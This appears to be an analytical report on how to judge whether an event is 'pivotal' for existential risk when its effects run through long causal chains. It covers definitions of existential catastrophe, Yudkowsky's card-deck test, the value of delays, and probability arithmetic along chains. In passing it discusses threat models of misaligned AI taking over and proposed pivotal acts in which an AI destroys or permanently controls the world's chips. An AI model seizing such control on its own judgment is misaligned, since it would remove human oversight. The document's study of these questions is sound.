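# Judging whether an event is pivotal for existential outcomes when its effects are indirect

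## The question and the terms it uses

In the study of existential risk, an event is pivotal if it changes the factors that determine whether humanity keeps or loses its long-run future. A war that killed everyone would plainly qualify. Events that act through a series of intermediate effects are harder to judge, because one can argue that almost any event affects human survival in that way. People who study or fund the prevention of existential disasters therefore need a way to distinguish the events that decide the outcome from the many more that affect it only slightly.

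The usual example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue), he imagines a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity and offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant would rather write a paper he knows he can finish, such as one on self-driving trucks putting drivers out of work. To qualify for a grant, he argues that his paper bears on human survival because AI causes unemployment, which could slow world economic growth. Slower growth, he continues, will make countries more hostile to each other, and hostile countries would find it harder to prevent an AI arms race, in which rivals rush to build powerful systems.

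Each step could happen, and nobody could show that the whole chain has exactly zero effect. The trouble is that the chain hardly depends on trucks. It could start with a bad harvest or a bank failure instead, and every step after slower growth would stay the same. Yudkowsky's own worry is practical. If people can justify projects by their effect on a common pool (a broad good with very many inputs, such as world growth or friendliness between nations), so many projects will qualify that people will choose the comfortable ones. The funder then pays for research that universities would have done anyway.

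The same reasoning applies to choices as small as what to eat for breakfast. A causal chain is a series of events in which each one makes the next more or less likely. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and Tarsney (2023) give the example of someone who eats a more expensive breakfast and so has less money to save. Less saving slightly lowers expected economic growth, and the present rate of growth makes some difference, good or bad, to the far future. They call this the Many Levers argument because population size, education, norms of tolerance and the relative power of states are also levers, and nearly every choice moves at least one of them.

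The other premise is the size of the future. Greaves and Tarsney mention stakes equivalent to 10^30 lives, or even 10^52. At the smaller figure, an act that changed the probability of survival by one part in 10^20 would be worth ten billion lives in expectation. They judge the argument "suggestive but inconclusive" because nobody knows whether an extra dollar spent on reducing existential risk does a hundred times as much good as a dollar spent on anti-malarial bednets, or more than ten billion times as much. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, the effect of a breakfast on the far future may well be negligible compared with its effect on the person eating it.

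It would be a mistake to dismiss indirect effects altogether. Greaves and Tarsney are convinced by a proposal to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to the minimum international standard, which more than half of countries fail to meet. Better clinics would allow doctors to detect and respond to a pandemic wherever it began. On most of the published estimates of extinction risk that they consider, the reduction in that risk alone would save more lives per dollar, in expectation, than the best-known near-term charities. Yet a rural clinic also affects extinction risk only through several steps. So we can infer very little from the number of steps in a causal chain until we specify what outcome it is supposed to lead to and what we are comparing it with.

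### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the term "existential catastrophe" is hard to define. She sorts the candidate definitions by whether they rest on extinction, lost value, lost expected value or lost potential. The choice of definition changes which events can qualify as pivotal.

Extinction is the simplest starting point for defining an existential outcome, but the definition needs careful wording. The heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does, and it would be no loss if our descendants evolved into a different species. Greaves therefore settles on the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This leaves out outcomes that worry researchers at least as much, such as a nuclear war whose survivors remain at subsistence level permanently, or a totalitarian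 regime that takes permanent control of the world. Under this definition, a causal chain that ended in such a regime could not make an event pivotal, however reliable each step was.

One can widen the definition to any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This includes the regime, but also some very odd cases. Suppose you help a stranger across a road, the small delay changes who meets whom and therefore which people are later born, and a century later this leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Under the wider definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks the verdict may be merely strange, because nobody could have foreseen it and refusing to help was just as likely to end badly. But it is a serious defect for judging indirect effects, because people decide what to work on beforehand, when nobody can confidently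 apply a definition that depends on how things actually turn out.

Using expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities, removes the difficulty. The road crossing no longer counts as pivotal, because the evidence available at the time gave no reason to expect it to make the future better or worse. Greaves prefers a definition of this kind, in which an existential catastrophe causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity.

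Most definitions in the literature refer to potential instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, probably the most cited, covers premature extinction and any permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. Toby Ord shortens this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. What these definitions cover depends on what potential means. If it means the best future that remains possible, a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown destroys no potential, since the best future is still possible. Greaves rejects that reading for this reason and concludes that potential, sensibly understood, is equivalent to expected value.

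Another dispute is over how large the loss has to be. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), ask why anyone who cares about the long run should attend only to drastic losses. Their example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future has a value of 100 with no extinction and no world government, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. They split such a result into existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe (here a gain of 1), and trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if catastrophe doesn't happen (here a loss of 5). Someone who looked only at catastrophes would choose the government, even though it lowers expected value overall.

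The arithmetic is sound, but the 5% is an assumption, and real cases may differ. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the argument, guesses that most potentially permanent arrangements that lead away from the best outcomes would leave the world less than 10% as good as it could have been. If so, most of these lesser losses are existential catastrophes anyway, but nobody has good evidence on whether the guess is right.

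Existential catastrophe here means human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. "Humanity" includes any successors who matter in the same way. A permanent loss of 5% of that potential doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, but preventing it could still be worth more effort than preventing a small risk of one.

### Comparing with what would have happened

All of these definitions involve an event bringing something about. Judging whether it did requires a counterfactual comparison, between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. A comparison of before and after can miss the effect. Suppose you stay at home on the night of a party where you would have met the person you'd have spent your life with. You were single on Friday and are still single on Saturday, so comparing the two days shows no change, but the counterfactual comparison shows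 a large loss. If the two of you have friends in common and would have met the following month anyway, the loss is small, so the comparison also has to include whatever would have made up for the missed meeting.

Greaves builds this into a formula. Let E be the expected value of the future on present evidence, E_C its expected value if event C were to happen, and E_X its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. Leaving permanence aside, C is an existential catastrophe when

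E − E_C > α(E − E_X)

where α is whatever one takes to be "a large fraction". She suggests 90% and says 50% would also be reasonable. To see what this demands, suppose there is an even chance of a future worth 100 and of one worth nothing, the same as extinction. E is then 50. An event that lowered the chance of the good future to 49% would cost one unit out of 50, or 2%, which is far below either threshold. Preventing it might still be an excellent use of money.

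Using E as the starting point can mislead, because E already includes the chance that C will happen. Suppose C leaves a future worth 10 instead of 100, on a scale where extinction is zero. If C has a 50% probability, E is 55 and C removes 45 of it, or 82%. If C has a 99% probability, E is 10.9 and C removes 0.9, or about 8%, even though C is equally destructive in both cases. For tracing chains, it is safer to compare the future with C to the future without it, which gives a difference of 90 at either probability.

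Greaves also distinguishes causing bad news from receiving it. In her example, hidden AI technology has made a world dictatorship permanent, but a resistance movement doesn't know this and still has hope. When its members find out, their expectations for the future become far worse, but the discovery hasn't changed what will happen. Ordinary conditional probability, here the probability of a bad future given the discovery, would make the discovery itself count as a catastrophe. Her formula avoids this by using counterfactual imaging, which shifts probability onto worlds where the event occurs and lets only the event's own effects differ. The same confusion can also arise in longer causal chains. A recession might be a sign that relations between two states are failing without contributing to that failure, and it would then be a mistake to include it in the chain as a cause.

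### The word "pivotal"

According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, the term "pivotal act" went up on Arbital in 2015, entered the poster's own conversations only around 2020, and spread quickly after MIRI released a set of dialogues in late 2021. The term originally covered both good and bad events that settled a win or a loss for humanity, drastically changed the probability of either, or changed the conditions under which a win or loss would later come about. The examples included an AI with alien values taking over the universe and using AI to prevent every hostile superintelligence, but not curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market.

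In conversation, people mostly used "pivotal" for good events, although the term also covered world-ending ones. MIRI's summary of a September 2021 dialogue between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo uses "pivotal acts" for actions that stop any future AGI system (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's) from destroying the world. The double meaning caused confusion. For example, the difficulty of the easiest pivotal event depends on whether destroying the world counts, since that looks much easier than saving it. On 16 November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, an edit to the page reserved "pivotal" for good events. It called world-ending events "existential catastrophes" and used "astronomically significant events" for both kinds together.

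The edit kept what Yudkowsky calls a guarded definition, one that is deliberately narrow because people will want to stretch it. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects that people had nonetheless begun applying the term to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. One reply was that a delay can qualify only if it comes with a plan for turning the extra years into a lasting win. Another participant wanted to drop the term because, in his view, it puts an artificial break into a continuous range of actions and draws people toward heroics. He contrasted this with nuclear power plants, which engineers make safe mainly through many layers of precaution. If he is right, some catastrophes may be averted without any decisive event to call pivotal.

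This report uses "pivotal event" in its older sense, which covers both good and bad events, because indirect chains can lead to rescues as well as disasters and the newer phrase is long. It means any event that passes the strict test, which requires the event to change what decides the outcome. A slight shift in the odds, such as the gain of one percentage point in Arbital's comparison with a deck of cards, isn't enough. "Pivotal act" has its current meaning, a good action that settles the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically raises the chance of that. The main rival to the strict test is a graded test, under which every event counts in proportion to how far it moves the probability of the outcome. Yudkowsky concedes that his qualitative line would be unnecessary if anyone could put solid numbers on each intervention. He doubts that anyone can, and much of the disagreement is about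 whether that doubt is justified.

Whichever test one prefers, one has to choose it before tracing the causal chain, since someone who chooses afterwards can pick a test that the chain will pass. The next step is to estimate how much each event in the chain changes the probability of the one after it, and how much of the effect remains at the end. Those estimates need checking against what economists and political scientists have found about links such as the one from slow growth to hostility. An effect that holds up also has to last, because one that fades within a generation leaves the long-run future unchanged. After that, it is fair to ask whether the argument relies on a chain too weak to matter in order to keep a favoured event relevant. If someone asks this earlier, the discussion tends to turn to the arguer's motives.

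## The strict test: does the event change what decides the outcome?

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Nobody can check that far ahead, so the definition needs a test that people can apply today. In the examples on Arbital, the test is whether the event changes both the main factors that determine success and the best strategy. If not, the event has left humanity's prospects roughly where they were, whatever other good or harm it did.

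An event can change the best strategy without much changing the chance of a good outcome. If the leading AI company moved to another country, for example, anyone trying to influence it would need new contacts and a new plan, yet the odds of a good outcome might hardly change. A change in the best strategy is useful evidence that an event matters, but the test also requires a large shift in the odds.

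### The card deck

Yudkowsky illustrates the test with a deck of cards. He argues that building voice-operated assistants doesn't stop anyone from building general AI later, in reply to people who think companies will build assistants instead because that is what consumers want. In his analogy, someone deals from a deck that holds a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, and many other cards. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a bad one. The deal continues until an ace or some other card that stops it turns up.

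| What the card does | Chance of ending on a red ace | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the deal permanently before any ace | Falls to zero, as does the chance of a black ace | Yes |
| Changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red | Rises from 10% to 90% | Yes |
| Makes a red ace slightly more likely | Rises from 50% to 51% | No, though highly desirable |
| Makes the dealing 1% faster or slower | Unchanged | No |
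| Adds or removes a card that isn't an ace | Unchanged | No |

A little arithmetic shows why the bottom two rows are easy. If a shuffled deck contains r red aces and b black ones, the chance that the first ace is red is r/(r + b). The formula doesn't include the number of other cards or the speed of dealing, so changing them has no effect on how the game ends. The card that moves the chance from 50% to 51% does have an effect, and with 10^30 lives at stake it would be worth 10^28 lives in expectation. Yudkowsky still chooses to exclude it, because it doesn't change the nature of the game.

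An event can also count as pivotal without ending the game. After the card that makes 90% of the aces red, the deal continues, and it would still end in disaster one time in ten.

### Sorting real and imagined events

The 90% card stands for a case that Arbital describes. An AI can build molecular machines, but its makers have barred it from modelling human minds in detail. Its operators tell it to make a device for scanning brains, which they use to copy fifty researchers into software and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a century of thought takes less than four days. The upload does not decide the outcome by itself, because the researchers might still fail to make superintelligence safe. But before it they were racing the rest of the world at equal speed, and afterwards they have almost unlimited time to check their work. They are also the only uploads in existence, and without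 the device there would be none. Yudkowsky thinks this could make the difference between a future with nearly all its possible value and one with almost none.

The theorem-proving oracle fails the test because nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world. In Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, because that sounds safe, and Bob objects that its goals could still go wrong. They end up with a machine that can only prove preselected theorems from the standard axioms of set theory. A second program checks each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. The oracle might advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment, but so do many other things. Yudkowsky allows that someone may think of a brilliant use for the oracle tomorrow, in which case MIRI would make it a priority.

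*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* collects possible uses of mathematical provers in order to refute the claim that they would be no help at all. It estimates that only two or three of the uses are practical with systems people will build before the singularity, and one commenter finds just one of them plausible. Even one practical use would refute that claim, but the strict test requires far more than some help.

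A cure for cancer would save millions of lives a year but fail the strict test, because AI developers would keep building the same systems and alignment researchers would still face the same unsolved problem. Yudkowsky gives the same verdict on a mass malfunction in which robotic cars deliberately run over pedestrians, since humanity would carry on afterward, though he admits that the disaster might have some influence on later AI development. This verdict is less secure than the one on cancer because it depends on a guess about how governments would react. If the deaths led every major power to ban advanced AI permanently, and nothing else would have done so, the malfunction would pass the test.

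The strict test doesn't exclude indirect effects. One of the existential catastrophes on Yudkowsky's list begins with a very detailed scan of a human brain, which reveals the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum and so leads rapidly to an AI with the wrong values. His good events include nanotechnology that gives its operators a direct route to some other pivotal act, such as preventing every hostile superintelligence. Both work through intermediate steps, but each step leads almost directly to the next. The argument that the paper on self-driving trucks is pivotal has to pass through world economic growth, and truckers' jobs are only one of thousands of influences on that growth.

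Yudkowsky lists two borderline cases without explaining them, though the entries around them offer some clues. The first is a widely used gene therapy that would bring anyone up to an IQ of at least 120. He counts intelligence enhancement as potentially pivotal if the best enhanced people become clearly smarter than the smartest people alive now. He doesn't count an expensive treatment that adds five points and works unreliably on people who are already very smart. The test seems to be whether anyone becomes able to solve problems that nobody can solve today. The gene therapy wouldn't do that directly, because it only helps people who would otherwise score below 120. But only about one person in eleven now scores 120 or more, and a world where everyone did might have many more capable researchers and better governments.

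His other borderline case is a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies. If the monitoring worked and lasted, it could prevent any of these technologies from being used, which would certainly count as pivotal. If the government fell apart after thirty years, or missed one hidden laboratory, it would only have delayed them. Whether the case counts therefore depends on how durable and thorough the monitoring was.

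### When a delay counts

In the card model, a slower deal can't change the outcome because the order of the cards is fixed. In reality, people can use the extra time to change the remaining cards, so delays are harder to judge.

A delay is pivotal only if someone has a plan for using it, and the comments on Raymond Arnold's post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* include examples with specific lengths of time. If someone has a second plan that will bring lasting success provided humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, an act that secures those six years is pivotal. Another participant's default proposal was to delay AGI by ten years and solve the alignment problem in that time. They expected the problem to be much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but not easy enough to solve within OpenAI's lead at the time, which was about six months. Arnold replied that when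 he had talked in person with people who called a delay alone pivotal, they seemed not to have realized that they also needed a plan for using it.

It is risky to rely on a delay of a fixed number of years. The participant who gave the six-year example preferred acts that allow a delay to last as long as necessary, because the assumption that people will manage something very novel within a set period often turns out to be false.

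The same question arises about Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of a pivotal act, which is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. In a passage that *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes, he argues that this would stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later, and he scorns gentler measures such as "improving public epistemology". Barten (2025), in *We should think about the pivotal act again*, asks what would stop people from building new chips. If nothing would, burning the old ones only causes a delay. A system that could destroy every chip once could presumably do it again, but then its continuing control over chips would pass the test rather than the single burning.

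A more recent proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes both halves. It comes from a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario AI 2027. Semafor describes it as a temporary pause in frontier research, agreed between the United States and China, that would give the industry time to build safeguards. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would prohibit rapid progress driven by automated AI research, so superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Developers would also have to publish their training methods and alignment techniques, which should speed up safety research. If the deal broke down, any computing power the parties had added since signing would be destroyed, so nobody could resume from a stronger position.

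This has the right form to count as pivotal, since the plan specifies how to use the time and guards against it ending suddenly. But it would actually be pivotal only if about fourteen years of open research were enough to solve alignment. Nobody knows whether that is enough, so the plan still relies on the kind of deadline the commenter distrusted.

### Where the line falls

Arbital uses only the word "drastically" to distinguish a card that raises the chance of a red ace to 51% from one that raises it to 90%. The word also doesn't specify how to measure the change. An event that raises the chance of success from 1% to 10% adds nine percentage points and makes success ten times as likely. One that raises it from 90% to 99% also adds nine points, but it makes success only a tenth more likely and removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of failure. Both events are worth the same in expectation,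 but either could look drastic or modest depending on the measure.

One could borrow Greaves's thresholds for existential catastrophes, which are losses of 90% or 50% of expected value. A good event would then count as pivotal if it removed at least that fraction of the expected loss. Starting from an even chance of success, it would have to raise the chance to 95% under the strict threshold or 75% under the lenient one. Yudkowsky's own example, a rise from 10% to 90%, would narrowly fail the strict threshold because it removes only 89% of the expected loss. The lenient threshold fits his examples better, but they don't require it.

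The vagueness is harmless for some purposes. In *Disputing Definitions*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky describes two people arguing over whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound, although they agree about everything that happens in the forest. Similarly, two funders who agree that a treaty would raise the chance of survival from 50% to 65% have little to gain from arguing over whether to call it pivotal. Most of the projects that worry Yudkowsky also fall far below the threshold for being pivotal, and the truck paper would fail every threshold proposed so far.

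It matters more when someone uses the line to allocate money or effort. Forty separate gains of one percentage point would take humanity from 50% to 90%, and a funder who rejected each as too small would miss all 40 points. Critics who think safety comes mainly from many small changes take this point much further. The test also applies to events, but funders pay for attempts to bring them about, which may fail. A project with one chance in a hundred of moving the odds from 10% to 90% has an expected gain of 0.8 of a percentage point, less than that of a project certain to move them from 50% to 51%. Yudkowsky is aware of this, since he describes the aim as finding the largest gains within easiest reach, but the word "pivotal" describes only their size.

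People may also base further categories on the first one. A critic in the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complained that Yudkowsky and others divide events this way, then divide AI systems into strong ones that can perform pivotal acts and weak ones that can't. In the critic's account, they then separate the tools for understanding AI that work on weak systems from those that would work on strong ones. Each division loses information about the cases in between, so an error in the first can spread to the others.

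Yudkowsky defends a qualitative line partly because reliable numbers are lacking and partly because he expects loose estimates to err in favour of easier work. When something hugely important is neglected, it is often because something puts people off, such as the fear of spending years on a problem that may prove insoluble. People then turn to something easier, such as the truck paper. Even if the hard problem is insoluble, he says, that paper would make sense only if no neglected and workable project did more good.

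The defence still requires rough estimates of size. To decide that the oracle fails, Yudkowsky has to judge that its effect on the chance of success is unlikely to be large compared with everything else that advances mathematics. But rough estimates may be good enough, because someone who can't tell a gain of two points from a gain of five may still be able to tell either from a gain of eighty. The test is therefore most useful for a first sorting of projects and least useful for choosing between two in the middle of the range.

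### Who decides what the word means

Yudkowsky wants to protect the word "pivotal" as well as the idea, because people tend to stretch a test with a vague boundary. *Guarded definition*, a companion page, illustrates the problem with Alice, a researcher who studies how people buy food in supermarkets. She argues that shoppers are part of nature and are selecting things, so her work is about natural selection and a programme on evolutionary biology should fund it. Bob and his colleagues then coin "ecologically natural selection" for cases such as birds breeding in the wild. If Alice claims that supermarkets are an instance of that too, she commits "an unusually strong discourtesy".

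Some readers rejected the appeal to manners. One commenter on the page thinks people usually stretch words out of confusion, not rudeness. A reader who gave up on the Arbital entry partway through left a longer complaint under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. This reader had never heard of a guarded term and argued that a few people can't make something rude by announcing that it is, since that takes much wider agreement. The reader was also fairly sure that the "AI alignment researchers" mentioned in the entry were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. The reader called the effect "frame control", meaning roughly that a writer sets the terms on which others have to think about a subject, but didn't believe Yudkowsky had intended it.

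Arnold agreed that there was some frame control in the entry but thought the reaction oversensitive. Yudkowsky had coined the term because he considered the idea important, and Arnold found it odd to refuse to learn what he meant by it. Another participant asked how anyone could reason carefully with technical terms if people kept diluting their meanings in ordinary conversation. Participants also suggested making a polite request instead of accusing people of discourtesy, and choosing a duller name, such as "gigayear benefit", that nobody would be tempted to borrow.

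Some guarding does seem reasonable. Pruś and Macagno (2024) note in *When Meaning Becomes Controversial* that arguments often arise from pseudo-agreements, in which people accept the same statement but understand one of its terms differently. A funder and an applicant who both say they support "AI safety" may be in that position. People also misread "pivotal act" in ways unrelated to grants. Mayer (2023) complains in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* that many take it to mean letting an AI take over the world, so he wants them to return to the original definition.

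A better objection to the courtesy rule than the one about frame control is that it gives the people who set a term aside a veto over borderline cases, the only ones reasonable people are likely to dispute. According to *Guarded definition*, a new case may come under the term only if it clearly belongs there and those people agree that it does. Hitchcock's *Definition* distinguishes reporting how people use a term from stipulating a meaning for it and from advocating one. Yudkowsky is free to stipulate what he means by "pivotal", but that doesn't oblige everyone else to adopt his meaning or make a project outside it unimportant.

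Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Taboo Your Words* recommends replacing a troublesome word with a statement of what one means by it, which could avoid this dispute. A funder could drop "pivotal" and ask for projects that would raise the chance of humanity's survival by at least ten percentage points if they succeeded. The applicant with the truck paper would then have to defend a numerical estimate of the paper's effect instead of relying on a loose meaning of "pivotal", and the funder would have to explain why the threshold was ten points and not five.

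## Measuring the effect of a long causal chain

A funder applies the graded test by asking how many percentage points a project would add to humanity's chance of survival. This test has no threshold for an applicant to argue about. The funder would give the paper on self-driving trucks a very small number instead of refusing it.

### Why small changes might count

The main argument for the graded test is that extinction would be so great a loss that even a small change in its probability matters. About eight billion people are alive today, so an event that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, more than a programme certain to save 5,000 people. The advantage is far larger if future people count too. Such an event would fail the strict test by a wide margin, but bringing it about could still be the best use of the money.

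The graded test also gives the same total whether a set of changes is counted as one event or several. Suppose a treaty has ten articles, and each raises the chance of survival by four percentage points. The whole treaty adds forty points and probably passes the strict test, but no single article does. The strict test's verdict therefore depends on whether the treaty is counted as one event or ten, while the graded test gives a total of forty points either way.

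Measuring such an effect requires numbers, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can supply them. No data could reveal a one-in-a-million difference in the chance of something that has never happened. An estimate that small might easily be a thousand times too high, or have the wrong sign. Expected value also depends on how much an outcome is worth, not just on its probability. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán varies assumptions such as how long a reduction in risk lasts, to work out when such reductions should be a global priority. The same cut in this year's risk is worth much less if the danger soon returns.

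The best reply to Yudkowsky is that one can divide a causal chain into links, estimate each link from evidence or comparable cases, and combine the estimates, instead of guessing the whole effect at once. This can still go badly wrong if one measures a link against the wrong alternative or combines the estimates by the wrong rule.

### Measuring a single condition or event

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes a measure for risk factors, which are conditions that make existential catastrophe more likely but are not existential catastrophes themselves. A factor's contribution is the current existential risk minus the risk if the factor were at its minimum. If the risk this century is 15%, and would be 13% with the factor at its minimum, the factor contributes two percentage points. Ord took the idea from global health, where researchers estimate how much illness would disappear if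 nobody smoked. The measure puts wars and asteroids on the same scale, and Ord guesses that great-power war may account for as much as a tenth of all existential risk this century.

If we measure an event's contribution by how much removing it would reduce the risk, the contributions of several events can add up to more than the total risk. For example, if a catastrophe requires both a war and a failed harvest, removing either would prevent it, so each contributes the whole risk. A funder who added the two figures would count the same lives twice.

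The measure is most useful for setting an upper limit. A project that works only by making great-power war less likely can't reduce existential risk by more than the total contribution of such wars. If it removes a hundredth of the danger of war, it reduces existential risk by roughly a hundredth of that contribution. How much of a factor anyone can remove is a separate question. *A critique of The Precipice* argues that Ord hardly tries to estimate how easy each risk is to reduce, although he admits that this is a key consideration in setting priorities.

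Ord's measure suits lasting conditions better than single events. For events, a useful concept is the critical juncture, which comes from debates in political science about which moments set an institution on its later course. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome in question. The paper measures how critical a juncture was in two ways. The probability jump is how far the probability of the outcome rose, with extra weight if it ended up close to certainty. Temporal leverage is how long the effects lasted compared with the length of the juncture itself.

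Suppose a decision taken years before an outcome raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, and another taken hours beforehand raised it from 0.9 to 0.95. The later decision may look more decisive because the outcome followed at once, but Capoccia and Kelemen argue that the earlier one could be more critical. In the version of the score they suggest, the probability jump is

(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)

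where P₀ is the lowest probability just before or during the juncture and P₁ is the probability afterwards. The earlier decision scores 0.33 and the later one 0.05. They don't expect historians to calculate such scores. The formula is meant to show what people are already comparing when they argue about which moment mattered more.

One example is January 1933, the month that ended with Hitler's appointment as German chancellor. The historian Henry Turner thinks that a return to full democracy was no longer possible by then, but that about a dozen men could still have steered Germany towards a military regime instead. The juncture lasted one month, and the Nazi regime that followed lasted twelve years, 144 times as long.

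For extinction, temporal leverage is of very little use, because the effect is permanent however long the juncture lasted. That leaves the probability jump, which has to be measured carefully. In a nuclear crisis, for example, the chance of survival might fall from 99% to 70%, until an officer's refusal to launch brings it back to 99%. Comparing the day before with the day after would show no change. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore use the lowest point during the juncture, and they count near misses as critical even when everything returns to normal.

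The officer deserves credit for the full 29 points only if nobody else would have stopped the launch. To judge such claims, Capoccia and Kelemen recommend comparing what happened with available options that people seriously considered and narrowly rejected. They also endorse a rule against comparisons over periods so long that other things were unlikely to stay equal. This is a serious problem for anyone tracing a chain over several decades, and another reason to examine the links separately.

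### Multiplying along the chain

A link effect is how much one event changes the probability of the next, compared with its not happening. Suppose event A affects event C only by way of event B. The probability of B is b₁ if A happens and b₀ if it doesn't, and the probability of C is c₁ if B happens and c₀ if it doesn't. Then

P(C if A happens) = b₁c₁ + (1 − b₁)c₀

P(C if A doesn't happen) = b₀c₁ + (1 − b₀)c₀

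Subtracting one from the other gives

effect of A on C = (b₁ − b₀)(c₁ − c₀)

A's effect on C is therefore the product of the two link effects. Each event added to the chain multiplies this product by one more link effect. A negative link effect, where one event makes the next less likely, reverses the product's sign.

Consider a chain with four links, each of which raises the probability of the next event from 0.4 to 0.5.

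| Event | Probability if the first event happens | Probability if it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Fourth | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.001 |
| Fifth | 0.4445 | 0.4444 | 0.0001 |

The first event raises the probability of the last by one in ten thousand. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* treats a probability as the proportion of possible worlds in which something happens. In these terms, the last event happens in 4,445 out of 10,000 worlds where the first event happens, compared with 4,444 out of 10,000 where the first event doesn't.

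In 10,000 worlds where the first event happens, it causes only one extra case of the last event. Multiplying the four probabilities of 0.5 gives 0.0625, which is 625 times too high as a measure of this effect. That figure is the probability that the complete sequence occurs once the first event has happened, but the last event would have been almost as common without the first. An applicant who says that each step in his argument is "as likely as not" has usually given these probabilities without saying how likely each step would be if the one before it had not happened.

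The product of several link effects can't be larger than the smallest of them, so one weak link makes the whole chain weak. Three links of 0.9 and one of 0.01 give about 0.007. Length weakens a chain much less if every link is strong. Four links of 0.9 give 0.66, which explains how Yudkowsky can treat a brain scan that leads rapidly to a badly designed AI as a catastrophe while dismissing the truck paper. Anyone testing such an argument should therefore look for its weakest link first, because a convincing case for the other links won't compensate for it.

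### When each stage needs the one before

Multiplying the plain probabilities gives the right answer if each event is impossible without the one before it, because each link effect is then the plain probability minus zero. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes the path to human extinction as a chain of this kind. A danger first has to cause a catastrophe despite efforts to prevent it. The catastrophe then has to reach a global scale despite people's response. Finally, it has to kill everyone or prevent a long-term recovery, even though people live all over the planet and some have several years of stored food.

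They write the probability of extinction from a given danger as

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and e is 0.1, the probability of extinction is 0.01. Halving any one of the three lowers it to 0.005. An early link can therefore matter as much as the last one, and a safety rule that halves the number of escapes from laboratories would do as much against an engineered plague as shelters that halved the chance of its killing everyone.

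Equal absolute cuts to the three probabilities don't reduce the risk equally. With the same numbers, taking 0.05 off e lowers the probability of extinction by 0.005, but taking 0.05 off g lowers it by only 0.001. A cut to one probability has a larger effect when the other two are large. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three a given budget could halve the most times. A probability close to 1 is usually a poor target. For example, if a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

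Dangers differ in how they grow. In a nuclear war, a few people at the top of a chain of command can cause enormous damage in one or two steps. An epidemic grows through many smaller steps, which gives people more opportunities to interrupt it. Long political and economic chains can also be interrupted, since governments may notice a recession or a worsening quarrel and respond. Estimates of the later links should include those responses.

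The model covers only extinction, so a permanent dictatorship would need different stages. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also admit that they ignore interactions between the three defences. But the model explains how a remote event can matter without directly threatening anyone's survival, by weakening a defence against something else. They mention the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to the one where the planes collided, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and takeoff.

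According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the collision was possible only because of the attack. Even so, the attack may have only slightly increased the chance of a collision at the time. If congestion of this kind leads to a collision once in ten thousand cases, the attack raised the probability from almost nothing to 0.0001. People who know the outcome can easily confuse an event that was necessary for it with one that made it likely.

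### What the simple product leaves out

The chain rule assumes that the first event brings about the whole of the second. When many events contribute to a common pool, such as world growth, each usually supplies only a tiny part. Suppose a fall of two percentage points in world growth would raise the chance of a major crisis between two powers by 0.1. A bank failure that lowers world growth by 0.002 points causes a thousandth of that fall, so if effects are proportional, it raises the chance of a crisis by 0.0001. Someone who argues that the failure "slows growth" and then uses 0.1 for the next link overstates its effect a thousandfold.

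The crisis may begin only when growth falls below some threshold. If nobody knows where the threshold is, a small fall in growth has a small chance of crossing it, so the expected effect may be about the same as it would be without a threshold.

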